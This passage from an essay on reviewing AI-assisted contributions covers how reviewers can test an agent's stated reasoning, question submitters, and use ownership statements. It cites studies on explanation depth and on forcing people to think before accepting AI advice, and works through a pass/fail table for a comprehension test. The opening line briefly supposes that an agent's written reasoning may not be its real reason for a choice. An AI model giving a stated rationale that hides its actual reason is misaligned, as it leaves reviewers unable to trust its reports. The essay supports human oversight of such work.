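The reasoning is still useful because the reviewer can test its claims. If the agent wrote that a fourth retry would make customers wait too long, the reviewer can measure the delay. The result shows whether the argument is sound, even if the agent had some other reason for its choice.

### Questioning the submitter

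A reviewer who wants to know whether a person understands the work can ask them directly. For the payment change, a colleague could ask what happens if the bank takes the money but reports an error, which refused payments the program should never retry, and what the engineer would change first if customers complained about double charges. The colleague can check the first answer by running the code, but the other two require judgments that the engineer should have made before submitting the change.

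Some projects could start by requiring an ownership statement, in which the submitter declares that they can explain and maintain the change. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, twice as many reviewers said they pause over unclear ownership when AI wrote the change as when a person did. With a statement, a reviewer knows whom to question, and the submitter has a reason to prepare. If reviewers never ask questions, submitters could paste in the statement as boilerplate, like the text in the 95 ICLR papers. No one seems to have run an experiment yet on whether such statements make submitters read their drafts more carefully.

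The evidence for making people explain things is better. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. Participants lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. A submitter who has read a model's clear explanation may have the same false confidence, and could discover it by writing a few sentences without the model's help before a colleague reviews the work.

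Jarmak recommends a similar check before people give agents more freedom. Reviewers would predict which parts of the system an action affects and how to undo it, and only then see the answer. Nobody has tested this exact procedure, but Jarmak cites a related 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 participants. People accepted less wrong advice from an AI system when they were made to think first, for example by giving their own answer. Showing them explanations did not have this effect. Participants liked the most effective versions least, so a company that judged such checks by how much its staff liked them would probably drop the version that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

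The greCAPTCHA experiment, which asked researchers questions about their own papers and unfamiliar ones, provides the most direct evidence on questioning submitters. Its AUC of 0.90 is consistent with a test that passes about 82% of people who understand a work and 18% of those who don't, if scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. In the earlier example, 60 of every 100 submitters understand their work, and polish no longer helps a reviewer identify them.

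| Out of 100 submitters | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| From the 60 who understand | 49 | 11 |
| From the 40 who do not | 7 | 33 |
| Chance that the submitter understands | 87% | 25% |

A pass would raise the reviewer's confidence from 60% to 87%, more than polish did before AI. This estimate is optimistic, because a submitter who has skimmed the draft is harder to catch than someone unfamiliar with the paper. The test would also fail 11 people who do understand their work, perhaps because they are nervous or less fluent in the language. A poor answer is therefore a reason to ask more questions or read more closely, but is not enough on its own to reject the work.

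A submitter can have a chatbot answer a reviewer's emailed questions, but a live conversation makes this harder and lets the reviewer follow up on a vague reply. The oral defence of a doctoral thesis is similar, though a thesis examiner can spend hours on one candidate. A 15-minute conversation about each of the 2,475 pull requests that Bun's bot had open in July would take reviewers about 620 hours, plus the submitters' time.

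Reviewers could question submitters about changes that could do serious harm and about a random sample of the rest. If submitters don't know which changes a reviewer will choose, they have some reason to understand all of them. A project could also use the sample to estimate how many of its submitters can explain their work, which it can't learn from disclosure statements or session logs.

Later reviewers benefit only if someone writes down the questions and answers. A programmer who inherits the payment code a year later will not have heard the conversation, and under US audit rules an oral explanation alone cannot replace missing evidence. A short note could record that the engineer considered refused cards and chose to keep three retries, and who asked about it. But when one copy of Claude prompts another, as in many of Bun's pull requests, there may be no submitter to question. The project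 would first have to assign the change to a person and give them time to study it.
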